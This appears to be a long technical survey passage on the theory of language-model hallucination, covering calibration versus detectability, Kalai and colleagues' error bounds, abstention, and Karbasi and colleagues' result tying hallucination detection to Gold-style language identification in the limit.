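The first set, like the constant 0.6 in Yona and colleagues' example, doesn't help find the 20 mistakes. Kalai and Vempala describe the same weakness in a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. The second set is also calibrated, since 72 of 80 is 90% and 8 of 20 is 40%, but it helps somewhat. The third set is badly calibrated, because the model is always right when it reports 0.51 and always wrong when it reports 0.50, yet a detector with a threshold between those two numbers would find every mistake.

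Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration of the first two sets, since calibration depends on averages over groups of answers. Every AUROC would stay the same, because discrimination depends only on how the answers are ordered. A theorem that assumes calibration therefore assumes very little about whether anyone can tell individual correct answers from false ones.

Weak discrimination is still a practical problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) examines how confident several models are when they judge whether a text contains a hallucination. Only 10% of the wrong verdicts from one judge, clef, had a confidence of 0.9 or more. The paper treats gpt-6-luna and especially gpt-6-sol as more worrying, because their wrong verdicts were most common at the highest confidence, much like their correct ones. Every judge's accuracy at a given confidence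 also varied with the type of hallucination, so a threshold that works for one type may fail for another.

### Generating an answer and judging one

A newer result, which first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connects generation with classification. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the latest version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. The paper turns a language model into a classifier that answers "Is this valid?" and shows that a model whose classifier does badly must also generate many errors. This is a bound on the errors a model generates, but readers can easily mistake it for a limit on detectors.

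Divide all plausible texts into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. As before, p is the source of the training data, which contains no errors, and g is the model. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. To test the classifier, flip a coin for each item. On heads, draw a valid text from p, and on tails, pick an error from E with every error equally likely. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. For any model,

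error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is g(E), the probability that the model generates an error. The term |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. δ is the difference between g(T) and p(T), where T is the set of texts the classifier accepts. δ is a weak measure of miscalibration because it compares the model with the source at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small for the same reason it tends to produce calibration in general.

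The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each error is the test item with probability 1/(2|E|). If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. So the probability that the model generates an error in T is at least twice the probability that the classifier makes a mistake there.

The classifier's mistakes among the rejected texts are the valid ones. The source produces only valid texts and supplies half the test items, so twice the probability of these mistakes is 1 − p(T). The model generates rejected texts with probability 1 − g(T), which differs from 1 − p(T) by δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability on rejected texts can fall on valid ones, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding this result to the one for accepted texts gives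 the inequality.

In the 1,000-fact world, the cutoff is 1/999,000, or about 0.000001. The classifier built from the memorize-and-spread model accepts the training facts and rejects everything else. It rejects every error in the test, but also half of the valid items, because half of the facts drawn from the source are missing from the training data. Its misclassification rate is therefore 25%, and δ is 0. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 0.50 − 0.001 = 0.499, just below the actual rate of 0.49975.

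The detector with a misclassification rate of 25% is almost the same as the one with an AUROC of 0.9998. On the model's own outputs, it is wrong 250 times in a million, or 0.025%. Its error rate is much higher on the test because a quarter of the test items are facts that the model has never seen, and the model hardly ever generates those.

The mismatch can go the other way too. Suppose a model gives one false statement a probability of 0.5 and each of the 1,000 facts a probability of 0.0005. The classifier built from it accepts all the facts and rejects every error but that one, so its misclassification rate is about 0.00005%, and δ is again 0. But on the model's own outputs the classifier is wrong half the time, because it accepts the false statement. That statement is also the most probable output, so using low probability as a sign of falsehood gives an AUROC of 0.

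The inequality shows that a high misclassification rate implies a high error rate, but a high error rate implies nothing about the classifier. The misclassification rate also implies little about how well errors can be detected in the model's own outputs. The models in the two examples are both wrong half the time, but this method can check one almost perfectly and cannot check the other at all.

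Villani and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the 2025 version of the same result. They cite it as showing that classifying hallucinations is computationally easier than generating valid text, and treat this as a reason to build detectors. Their reading is closer to the direction of the inequality, since any model that rarely errs yields a good classifier for the test. But the result concerns error rates, not computing time. The test also draws its errors at random from E, while a detector in practice faces the errors a model is most likely to make.

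### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid text, so a model that always gives this answer has an error rate of zero. The inequality allows this because δ is large for such a model unless the training data also consist almost entirely of "I don't know".

Adding some "I don't know" answers to the training data does not stop a calibrated model from making up facts. Suppose 70% of the birthday questions in the training data are answered with a date and 30% with "I don't know." When asked about a person whose birthday never appeared in the data, a calibrated model will abstain 30% of the time and otherwise make up a date. It has learned how often people abstain, which is different from learning to abstain when it has no information.

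For questions like this, with one correct answer that follows no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, which adapts the monofact rate to prompts, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. The number m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, a model must get at least about 19% of its answers wrong.

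An observer with no source except the model could catch nearly all of these errors by asking it the same question twice. The calibrated model in the paper's example gives the memorized date when it has one and otherwise picks any day of the year with equal probability. Two answers from memory always match, but two made-up dates match only once in 365 times. Rejecting answers that disagree would therefore remove more than 99% of the falsehoods.

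Kalai and colleagues tried a similar check on four commercial models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them consistent, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. On 4,326 factual questions, the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20% and right answers from 37% to 34%. The check works less well on these models than on the idealized model, partly because real models sometimes repeat a mistake.

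A good detector can be used to reduce hallucinations by replacing each flagged output with "I don't know". In the 1,000-fact world, this would lower the memorize-and-spread model's hallucination rate from 50% to zero, but it would also remove 250 true statements per million outputs. The new system would not violate Kalai and Vempala's bound, because it would say "I don't know" half the time while the source never does, which makes its miscalibration 0.50. The bound therefore does not imply that detection from the model is impossible.

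The same condition explains why the researchers involved seem to disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Santosh Vempala as calling them inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". He is describing models that stay calibrated, whereas OpenAI's summary of his research with Kalai and colleagues calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

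### Proving that detection is impossible takes another theorem

Some researchers do argue that hallucinations are undetectable, but this requires a separate argument. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) first argues that an AI that reasons consistently must hallucinate. It then acknowledges that a separate algorithm might still catch the hallucinations, which would in effect give a hallucination-free AI, and offers another theorem to rule this out. According to that theorem, determining whether the AI has hallucinated is strictly harder than solving the original problem, even given a correct solution. The difficulty arises when a problem has many correct solutions. For example, if the task is to name a prime number, you can know that 7 is a correct answer without knowing whether 7,919 is one.

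The paradox is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' finding that generating valid answers is harder than judging them, because the two results use different standards. The paradox concerns whether any algorithm can give a guaranteed verdict on every problem in a certain collection, while Kalai and colleagues compare average error rates on a specific test.

Karpowicz also distinguishes the two kinds of claim. He describes Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a lower bound on how much hallucination to expect, and he attributes the claim that models cannot detect their own hallucinations to Banerjee and colleagues. As he reports it, their argument reduces self-detection to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so such a reduction would rule out a perfect detector but not one that is usually right.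 Mason and Anand's impossibility result applies only to observers who see nothing but the text. None of these arguments about detection depends on calibration or on how many facts appear only once in the training data.

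## Detecting hallucination from true examples alone: the theorem of Karbasi and coauthors

Karbasi and colleagues proved the result people usually cite against detectors themselves. They show that, for a given collection of candidate truths, a detector that sees only true statements can determine whether a model ever hallucinates if and only if a learner could identify the actual truth from such statements. Computer scientists have studied this learning problem since the 1960s and have proved it unsolvable for many collections.

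### The game

The theorem is about a game between a detector and an adversary. The game has a list of statements, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂ and so on. Either list can be infinite. A language here is a set of statements, and Karbasi and colleagues treat each candidate as a possible "world" consisting of the statements that are true in it. The detector can look up whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate.

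Before play begins, the adversary chooses

- a true language K from the list of candidates
- an order in which to present every statement in K, with or without repeats
- a set G of statements that the model can generate, which need not be one of the candidates.

The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K. At each step, the adversary reveals the next true statement. The detector may then check whether G contains each of finitely many statements. It must then output a verdict, either "hallucinates" or "does not hallucinate". It gets no feedback on its verdicts. Its memory and computing time are unlimited.

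A detector succeeds in the limit if only finitely many of its verdicts are wrong. In other words, there is some step t* after which every verdict is right:

verdict at step t = "does not hallucinate" exactly when G ⊆ K, for all t > t*

The step t* can depend on K, G and the order of the examples, and the detector does not have to identify when it has reached t*. A collection of candidates allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every K in the collection, every G and every order.

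In an example from the paper, the statements are the positive integers and Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i. Suppose K is the set of even numbers. A model that generates the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, although it leaves out half of the true statements. A model that generates the multiples of 3 hallucinates, because 3 is not even.

Detection is difficult because the examples never include a false statement. If the model can generate a statement that has not yet appeared among the examples, that statement may be false, or it may be true and the adversary has not presented it yet.

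### Gold's problem and Angluin's condition

Karbasi and colleagues adapted their game from one that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, partly with children's language learning in mind. Gold's adversary also lists all of K, but the learner has no model to check. After each example, the learner guesses which candidate is K, and it has to settle on a correct guess after finitely many changes. Gold called this identification in the limit.

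The survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes an easy case and a hard one. If the candidates are all the finite sets of statements, the learner can guess the set of examples it has seen so far. Once the adversary has presented every statement in K, this guess is correct and never changes again. But if the list contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set, no learner can identify every candidate on it.

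The obstacle is that correct examples cannot reveal when a guess is too large. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a child who thinks English includes sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". No amount of correct English would reveal the mistake, because every correct sentence also belongs to the larger language the child has in mind. The child could discover it only if someone said the sentence was wrong.

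In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections avoid this obstacle. Her condition is that every candidate L has a tell-tale, meaning a finite set T of statements from L that no smaller candidate inside L contains:

T ⊆ L, and there is no candidate L′ with T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

Once the adversary has listed all of T, the learner can guess L knowing that K is not a smaller candidate inside L. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale, because any candidate that contains 6 also contains every multiple of 6.

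If every candidate has a tell-tale, the learner can always guess the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared among them. A candidate that lacks some statement in K is ruled out once that statement appears. A candidate strictly larger than K never qualifies, because part of its tell-tale lies outside K and so never appears. K qualifies once its tell-tale has appeared. Since only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, the learner eventually settles on K.

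The condition is also necessary. If a learner can identify every candidate, then for any candidate L there must be some finite run of examples from L after which the learner keeps guessing L, whatever further examples from L follow. Otherwise, the adversary could list all of L in an order that kept the learner from ever settling on it. The statements in that run form a tell-tale for L, because if a smaller candidate inside L contained them all, the adversary could start with the same run and then list only the smaller candidate, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing L forever.

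There are two technical qualifications. If the learner has to be a computer program, tell-tales must exist and the program must have access to them, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes. The collection of candidates must also be countable, meaning that they can be arranged in a list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that identification is impossible for any uncountable collection. Intuitively, each guess depends on a finite run of examples, and there are only countably many such runs, so most of the candidates could never be guessed.

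### Detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable collection of languages allows hallucination detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification in the limit (Theorem 2.1). They do this by showing how to turn a detection procedure into an identification procedure, and vice versa.

It is easy to turn an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector passes the examples to the identifier and treats the identifier's guess as the true language. It then checks the first t statements on the list of all statements. If the model can generate any of these that is not in the guessed language, the detector outputs "hallucinates". Otherwise, it outputs "does not hallucinate".

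From some step on, the identifier's guess is K. If G lies inside K, the check never finds a false statement after that, so every verdict is right. If G contains a false statement, that statement has some position m on the list. Once the guess is K and t is at least m, the check finds the false statement at every step, so again every verdict is right.

For the multiples, an identifier can compute the greatest common divisor of the examples. Suppose K is the set of multiples of 6, and the adversary begins with 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 84 and 30. The greatest common divisor is 12 for the first seven steps and 6 from the eighth onward. The table shows the resulting verdicts on two models.

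| Steps | Identifier's guess | Model that generates the multiples of 6 | Model that also generates 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Multiples of 12 | Does not hallucinate (right) | Does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 6–7 | Multiples of 12 | Hallucinates (wrong) | Hallucinates (right, by luck) |
| 8–19 | Multiples of 6 | Does not hallucinate (right) | Does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 20 onward | Multiples of 6 | Does not hallucinate (right) | Hallucinates (right) |

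At steps 6 and 7, the detector flags the number 6 because it is not a multiple of 12. From step 8 on, the guess is correct, but the detector doesn't check the number 20 until step 20.

This method works for any K in the collection, because the greatest common divisor is correct once the smallest number in K appears, if not sooner. In the preprint of their paper, Karbasi and colleagues wrongly present the multiples as a collection for which no detector exists, but this mistake does not affect the theorem.

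Turning a detector into an identifier takes more ingenuity, because a detector outputs only a yes or no, while an identifier has to pick one candidate from a list that may be infinite. Karbasi and colleagues' solution is to treat the candidates themselves as models. At step t, the identifier does the following:

1. It takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples so far.
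2. For each remaining candidate, it runs a copy of the detector on the same examples, with that candidate in place of G.
3. It guesses the first candidate for which the verdict is "does not hallucinate". If there is none, it makes an arbitrary guess.

A candidate must contain all of K to include every example the adversary will ever list, and it must lie inside K to avoid hallucinating. Only K meets both requirements, as the table shows for the case where K is the set of multiples of 6.

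| Candidate | Contains all of K? | Lies inside K? | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1, 2 or 3 | Yes | No | The detector |
| Multiples of 4 or 5 | No | No | The examples (and the detector) |
| Multiples of 6 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Multiples of 12 | No | Yes | The examples |

The examples alone can never rule out the multiples of 1, of 2 or of 3, because each of these candidates contains all of K. Such overly large guesses made Gold's problem hard. Angluin's learner avoids them by using tell-tales, and here the detector is used instead.

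Both tests give the right result only eventually, and with infinitely many candidates, there may never be a step at which all the results are right. The identifier therefore picks the first candidate that passes. Only finitely many candidates come before K. Each one that lacks part of K drops out at some step. From some step on, the detector accepts K and rejects every earlier candidate that strictly contains K. After the latest of these steps, the identifier always guesses K. In the example, it needs correct results for only six candidates.

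The conversion adds little work beyond running the detector. At step t, the identifier has to look up the new example in each of the t − 1 earlier candidates and look up all t examples seen so far in the new candidate, for a total of 2t − 1 lookups.

Restricting the models to the list of candidates would not help either, because in this half of the proof the identifier runs the detector only on sets from that list. So if a collection does not allow identification, no detector can succeed on it, even if G is guaranteed in advance to be one of the candidates.

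### A collection that defeats every detector

The theorem establishes that some collections have no detector, but it does so indirectly, by way of identification. A direct example makes the reason easier to see. Let the candidates be

- all the positive integers
- for each odd number n, the numbers from 1 to n together with all the even numbers.

Let Sₙ be the candidate for n, so that S₁ contains 1 and the even numbers, and S₃ contains 1, 3 and the even numbers. The model can generate every positive integer, so it hallucinates if K is any Sₙ, but not if K is the set of all positive integers.

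Suppose the even numbers stand for truths of arithmetic, and the odd numbers stand for statements about a machine. The numbers 1, 3 and 5 mean that the machine ran on day 1, day 2 and day 3, and so on. If K is S₅, the machine ran for three days and then broke down for good. If K contains every number, the machine never breaks down. The model generates all of these statements, so the detector has to determine whether the machine runs forever. It sees only true statements, in an order the adversary chooses.

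The adversary starts by listing S₁, always taking the lowest number not yet listed. If the detector never outputs "hallucinates", the adversary lists all of S₁ and the detector fails, because every verdict is wrong. So the detector must eventually output "hallucinates". The adversary then starts listing S₃ instead, which is allowed because S₃ contains everything listed so far. The adversary lists at least one more number and keeps going until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, then switches to S₅, and so on.

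If one of these stages never ends, the adversary lists all of some Sₙ, while from some step on the detector outputs "does not hallucinate" and is wrong every time. If every stage ends, the adversary eventually lists every positive integer. K is then the set of all positive integers and the model does not hallucinate, but the detector outputs "hallucinates" at the end of each of the infinitely many stages. In both cases, the detector makes infinitely many mistakes.

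One possible detector outputs "hallucinates" whenever the last three examples include no new odd number. It succeeds for every Sₙ because each contains only finitely many odd numbers. The adversary defeats it as follows.

| Set the adversary is listing | Examples in this stage | Verdict after the last example |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1, 2, 4, 6 | Hallucinates |
| S₃ | 3, 8, 10, 12 | Hallucinates |
| S₅ | 5, 14, 16, 18 | Hallucinates |
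| S₇ | 7, 20, 22, 24 | Hallucinates |

Waiting for a million examples instead of three would not help, because the adversary could put a million even numbers between one odd number and the next. A single statement labeled as false, such as "the machine ran on day 4", would resolve the question immediately.

The adversary must choose K and the order of the examples in advance, but it can still base those choices on the detector's verdicts. The detector is a fixed procedure, so the adversary can work out all its verdicts beforehand. Johnson makes the same point about Gold's theorem, which has a very similar proof. In Johnson's version, the candidates include an infinite chain of languages, each strictly larger than the one before, and another language that contains exactly the sentences in the chain. The adversary moves up the chain whenever the learner settles on a guess.

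In Angluin's terms, the number n is a tell-tale for Sₙ, because every candidate that contains n contains all of Sₙ. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers fits inside some Sₙ, which is a smaller candidate. If we removed the set of all positive integers from the list, every remaining candidate would have a tell-tale, and detection would be possible.

The difficulty therefore comes from how the candidates relate to one another. Johnson criticizes several writers on language learning who blame the complexity of individual languages instead. If there is only one candidate language, a learner can identify it by always guessing it, however complex it is. An infinite collection is easy too if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first example identifies the language. Under Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, the difficulty of detecting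 hallucinations likewise comes from the relations among the candidates, not from the complexity of the world.

### Which collections allow detection

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from true examples is impossible for "most" collections of languages. "Most" is a judgment about the collections that computer scientists study, and the theorem doesn't establish what share of all collections is affected. One example is the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. This collection includes every finite set of strings and some infinite ones, so Gold's result rules out an identifier, and Theorem 2.1 then rules out a detector.

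*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) goes further and describes Gold as having ruled out "essentially any interesting collection of languages" that contains an infinite language. This is too strong, because Angluin proved that identification is possible whenever each statement belongs to only finitely many candidates. Under that condition, the first example leaves finitely many candidates, and later examples eliminate those that lack part of K. The remaining candidates are K and perhaps others that contain it, so their intersection is K. The collection of multiples meets Angluin's condition because each number has only finitely many divisors.

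Pattern languages are another example. A pattern such as "x was born in y" stands for all the sentences we can make by replacing x and y with text. If the replacements can't be empty, a pattern is never longer than a sentence that fits it, so each sentence fits only finitely many patterns, and identification is possible. If the replacements can be empty, patterns of any length may fit the same sentence. Lange and colleagues report that Daniel Reidenbach proved that identification is then impossible for alphabets of several sizes.

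Adding a single candidate can make detection impossible. Suppose we know that exactly one statement is false. Each candidate then consists of all the positive integers except one, and no candidate lies inside another, so tell-tales are easy to find. An identifier can guess that the false statement is the lowest number not yet listed. The adversary eventually lists every number below the false one but never the false one itself, so this guess becomes right and stays right.

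If it is also possible that every statement is true, the detector fails for the same reason as before. For a model that can generate every number, the adversary lists numbers other than 1 until the detector outputs "hallucinates". It then lists 1 and holds back the lowest number still missing until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, and so on. True examples are enough to find the one false statement when there is certain to be one, but not to determine whether one exists.

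### Easier tasks in the same game

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a similar game in which an algorithm has to generate true statements. After each example, the algorithm must output a statement the adversary has not yet listed, and from some step on, all its outputs must be true. The paper proves that an algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

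Every candidate in the counterexample's collection contains all the even numbers, so a generator that always outputs an even number not yet listed never hallucinates, whichever candidate is the true one. But no detector can determine, for this same collection, whether an arbitrary generator hallucinates.

*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) shows that generation remains possible with very little memory. An algorithm that remembers only the latest example and outputs an infinite set of statements at each step can succeed for every countable list of infinite languages, as long as the adversary never repeats an example infinitely often. By contrast, a learner that remembers only its previous guess and sees only the newest example cannot identify every language in a certain collection of three.

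This is compatible with the result of Kalai and colleagues that generating valid text is harder than classifying it, because the algorithm in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game can stick to a small, safe part of the truth, such as the even numbers, but a model that has to match its training data can't.

Judging individual statements is also easy if the detector only has to succeed in the limit. It can treat each statement as false until the adversary lists it, and as true from then on. Because the adversary eventually lists every true statement and never lists a false one, the detector makes only finitely many mistakes on each statement, whatever the collection of candidates.

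Like the list of training facts in the 1,000-fact world, this detector rejects every true statement it has not yet seen. It also doesn't solve the problem of judging a whole model. If K is the set of all positive integers, each number eventually appears, but infinitely many are still missing at every step. A detector that relied on the list would keep treating some of the model's true statements as false, so it would always conclude that the model hallucinates.

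## Which assumptions the theorem needs, and what labelled false examples change

The impossibility result of Karbasi and colleagues depends on G, the set of statements the model can generate, being infinite. If G is finite, true examples are enough for detection, whatever the collection of candidate worlds. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements on the list of all statements. It outputs "hallucinates" if G contains any of them that the adversary has not yet presented, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise. The detector thus treats each statement as false until it appears, which is eventually right about any one statement. For a finite G, it is eventually right about all of G at once, so its verdict is eventually correct. This can fail for an infinite G because, at every step, some true statements in G may not have appeared yet.

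Any chatbot with a limit on the length of its answers has a finite G, so the impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to it. An infinite G is still a reasonable idealization, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of up to 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, and no list of examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

Even for one statement, the guarantee is only that the verdict will eventually be right. Nobody knows when the limit has been reached, so the guarantee gives no particular confidence in the current verdict. Someone who uses the rule to check the title of Kalai's dissertation will reject the right title along with the three invented ones until the right one appears as an example, and the adversary can delay that for any finite number of steps. Random examples would have a similar problem, because a true statement with a one-in-a-million chance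 of being the next example is still missing after a million examples about 37% of the time.

### What the game gives the detector

Karbasi and colleagues deliberately chose success in the limit, because if a detector fails even with unlimited time, the cause can't be a shortage of data. They allow unlimited computation and assume error-free examples for the same reason. They concede that some real statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, but argue that this should make detection even harder.

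The argument works for these assumptions because each makes the detector's task easier. Clean data, for instance, matters a great deal. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, consider worlds in which exactly one statement is false. A learner can find the false statement from a list of true examples, but not if the list may contain one error, because the adversary can then present every statement, and this list fits every candidate equally well. A detector could not then determine whether a model that generates everything except the number 1 ever hallucinates.

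The detector can also freely check whether G contains any given statement. In the example of the machine that may or may not break down, the detector would fail even if we gave it the information in advance that the model generates every statement. Without evidence that something is false, it can't determine whether all those statements are true.

This makes the theorem a poor fit for the popular claim about signals from a single source. The detector already has a source besides the model, an endless list of true statements about the world. The game also has nothing corresponding to token probabilities or hidden states. The adversary chooses G and K separately, so the model need not have learned anything from the true statements. Real models have learned from mostly true text, and a detector may be able to use what they learned.

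### Random examples

Other assumptions make detection harder, most obviously that an adversary picks the order of the examples. Karbasi and colleagues say they chose this setting to simplify the exposition, and that techniques from earlier work extend their results to random examples.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas build on a result Dana Angluin published in 1988. In their setting, the examples are independent draws from a probability distribution the learner doesn't know. Every true statement has some chance of appearing, and false statements never appear. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a collection does not allow identification in Gold's game, then for every learner there is a world and a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/3, the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often. The chance of a wrong guess also doesn't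 fall to zero as the learner sees more data.

Drawing the examples at random doesn't help the detector, because the adversary can still choose the probabilities. In the machine example, the statement that the machine ran on day 2 might appear once in a million examples, and the one for day 3 once in a trillion. However many examples the detector sees before it answers, under some distribution the next true statement is unlikely to be among them.

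The learner can do better if it knows how often true statements tend to appear. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (1992) describes a learner that can compute a lower bound on the probability of each statement in each candidate world. This learner identifies the true world with probability one, provided a computer can check whether any given statement is true in any given candidate. Suppose we know that if the machine ran on day 4, at least 1% of all examples would mention it. If it did run, the chance of seeing 1,000 examples without a mention is at most about 0.004%, so after 1,000 such examples the learner has strong evidence that it did not.

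Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, discuss the same idea using the example of children learning words. A child who thinks "dog" means any animal will never hear a correct use of the word that contradicts this belief, but might notice that nobody calls a cat a dog. They prove that a learner can, with probability one, learn from such absences if the examples are drawn independently from one of a broad class of distributions that a computer can generate. Observed frequencies eventually contradict every wrong distribution, including those that give a false statement some chance of appearing. Vitányi and Chater object that negative results in this field often rely on sequences of examples designed to mislead the learner.

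Since an identifier can be turned into a detector, true examples are also enough for detection under these conditions. The impossibility therefore carries over to random data only when the detector has too little information about the distribution. How much information is available varies with the subject. If a long biography of a physicist never mentions a Nobel Prize, the physicist almost certainly didn't win one, but we can't infer anything from the absence of a stranger's birthday.

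### Candidate worlds and prompts

The theorem also needs infinitely many candidate worlds, because a detector always exists when there are finitely many. In that case, we can build a tell-tale for any candidate by picking, for each smaller candidate inside it, one of its statements that the smaller one lacks. For example, if we knew that the machine would break down within 1,000 days, true examples would eventually show how long it ran, though the detector might have to wait a very long time for the statement about its last day.

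Karbasi and colleagues also simplify the problem by leaving out prompts. They believe their results extend to models with prompts but leave this to future work. One way to include prompts is to treat each question-answer pair as a statement that is true if the answer is correct. The theorem then applies unchanged to a model's answers to all possible questions. But a user who asks one question usually wants only that answer checked, which is again the finite case.

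### Labeled falsehoods

In Karbasi and colleagues' second theorem, the adversary now has to present every statement, true or false, each with a correct label. The adversary still chooses the order, and the detector still has to judge an arbitrary set G. Under these conditions, a detector can succeed in the limit for every countable collection of candidate worlds (Theorem 2.3).

At each step, the detector checks whether G contains any of the statements labeled false so far. If so, it outputs "hallucinates". Otherwise, it outputs "does not hallucinate".

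If G lies inside K, it contains no false statement, so the detector never outputs "hallucinates" and is right at every step. If G contains a false statement, the adversary must present that statement at some step, labeled false. From then on the detector always outputs "hallucinates", which is right.

In the machine example, the verdict changes as soon as a statement about a day after the breakdown appears with the label "false". If the machine never breaks down, no such label appears and the verdict never changes.

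The proof does not use the true examples, so a list of all the falsehoods would be enough. It does not use the candidate worlds either, so the result also holds for uncountable collections. A verdict of "hallucinates" is final and comes with a counterexample, but "does not hallucinate" only means that the detector has not found a counterexample yet, so it can never certify that a model is free of hallucinations, however many labels it has seen.

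### The link to human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues present this theorem as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. They call expert feedback, especially negative examples, "critical and fundamentally necessary" for detection. The theorem shows that labeled falsehoods can make up for what true examples lack, but its setting is very different from the one in which developers collect feedback.

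The theorem doesn't specify how many labels a detector needs, because the adversary can present arbitrarily many true statements, or falsehoods the model would never generate, before the first useful example. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples needed as an open question. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with random labeled examples, a learner's chance of identifying the wrong world can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use this result to calculate how many labels are needed.

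People who give feedback usually look at the model's own answers, which is a much better way to find errors than going through a list of all statements. If 1% of a model's outputs are false, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one falsehood about 95% of the time. If one in a million is false, the same chance requires about three million outputs. The sample size depends on the hallucination rate, but the theorem doesn't involve that rate, since a single false statement in G counts as hallucination however improbable it is.

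The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. Suppose all statements are labeled true except one that the model can generate, which is labeled false. The model hallucinates if that label is right, but not if it is wrong and every other statement is true. A detector that must allow for one wrong label receives the same list in both cases, so it can't succeed in both. Asking several experts about the same statement would help if their mistakes were independent, but the game doesn't allow this. Karbasi and colleagues also leave noisy labels to future work.

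Perhaps the largest gap is that the detector in the proof never generalizes. It flags a statement only after an expert has labeled that statement false. Karbasi and colleagues cite the success of a classifier by Azaria and Mitchell, which reads a model's hidden states, as evidence that labeled examples help. But that classifier learned from a limited set of labeled sentences and then judged new ones. The theorem gives no reason to expect this to work, because it assumes no connection between the labeled statements and the rest.

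### True examples with annotations, and pairs that disagree

Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, show that adding a short annotation to each true example can serve as an alternative to labeled falsehoods. They compare these annotations to comments in computer code. A statement is a string of symbols, and its annotation is a sequence of colors, one for each prefix of the statement, including the empty string. The colors depend on which world is the true one. With an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colors are enough to make every countable collection identifiable.

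Charikar and colleagues choose the colors so that whenever one world lies strictly inside another, some statement in the smaller world has different colors in the two worlds. A learner whose guess is too large will therefore eventually receive a true statement whose colors don't match that guess. True examples without colors could never reveal this mistake. An identifier can be turned into a detector, so detection also becomes possible for every countable collection, without any false examples.

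Two colors are enough in the machine example. Suppose every true statement is colored red if the machine eventually breaks down and blue if it runs forever. The detector would then know from the first example whether a model that generates everything hallucinates. But whoever adds the colors has to know already whether the machine will break down, so the colors supply the missing evidence of falsehood in another form.

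Li and colleagues study a weaker kind of information, in which each observation is an unlabelled pair of one true statement and one false one. Every true statement must appear in some pair. Suppose the true statements are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in one candidate world and b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on in another, with none in common. One example known to be true would show which world is the real one. But the pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and so on fit both worlds, so a detector given only those pairs can't determine whether a model that generates all the a's is always right or always wrong.

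If we exclude worlds where every statement is true or every statement is false, such pairs are never better than true examples for identifying a world from error-free data. They can be better when the data contains errors. For example, if exactly one statement is false, every correct pair contains it, so a learner can look for the statement that nearly all pairs share. This works even if any finite number of pairs are wrong, whereas a single error in a list of true examples makes identification impossible.

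Human feedback often compares two answers and identifies the better one. Li and colleagues distinguish their pairs from such comparisons because the comparisons have a direction. A rater's preference can also be less informative than either kind of label, since both answers may be false.

### Rates instead of a single verdict

The game can be softened by asking how much a model hallucinates instead of whether it ever does. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) does this for algorithms that generate statements. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, a generator may make only finitely many errors. The paper allows infinitely many, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error is at most β. For every β above 0, it constructs a collection of worlds for which the lowest error rate a generator can achieve is β. For some other collections, the adversary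 can prevent a generator from ever producing a correct new statement.

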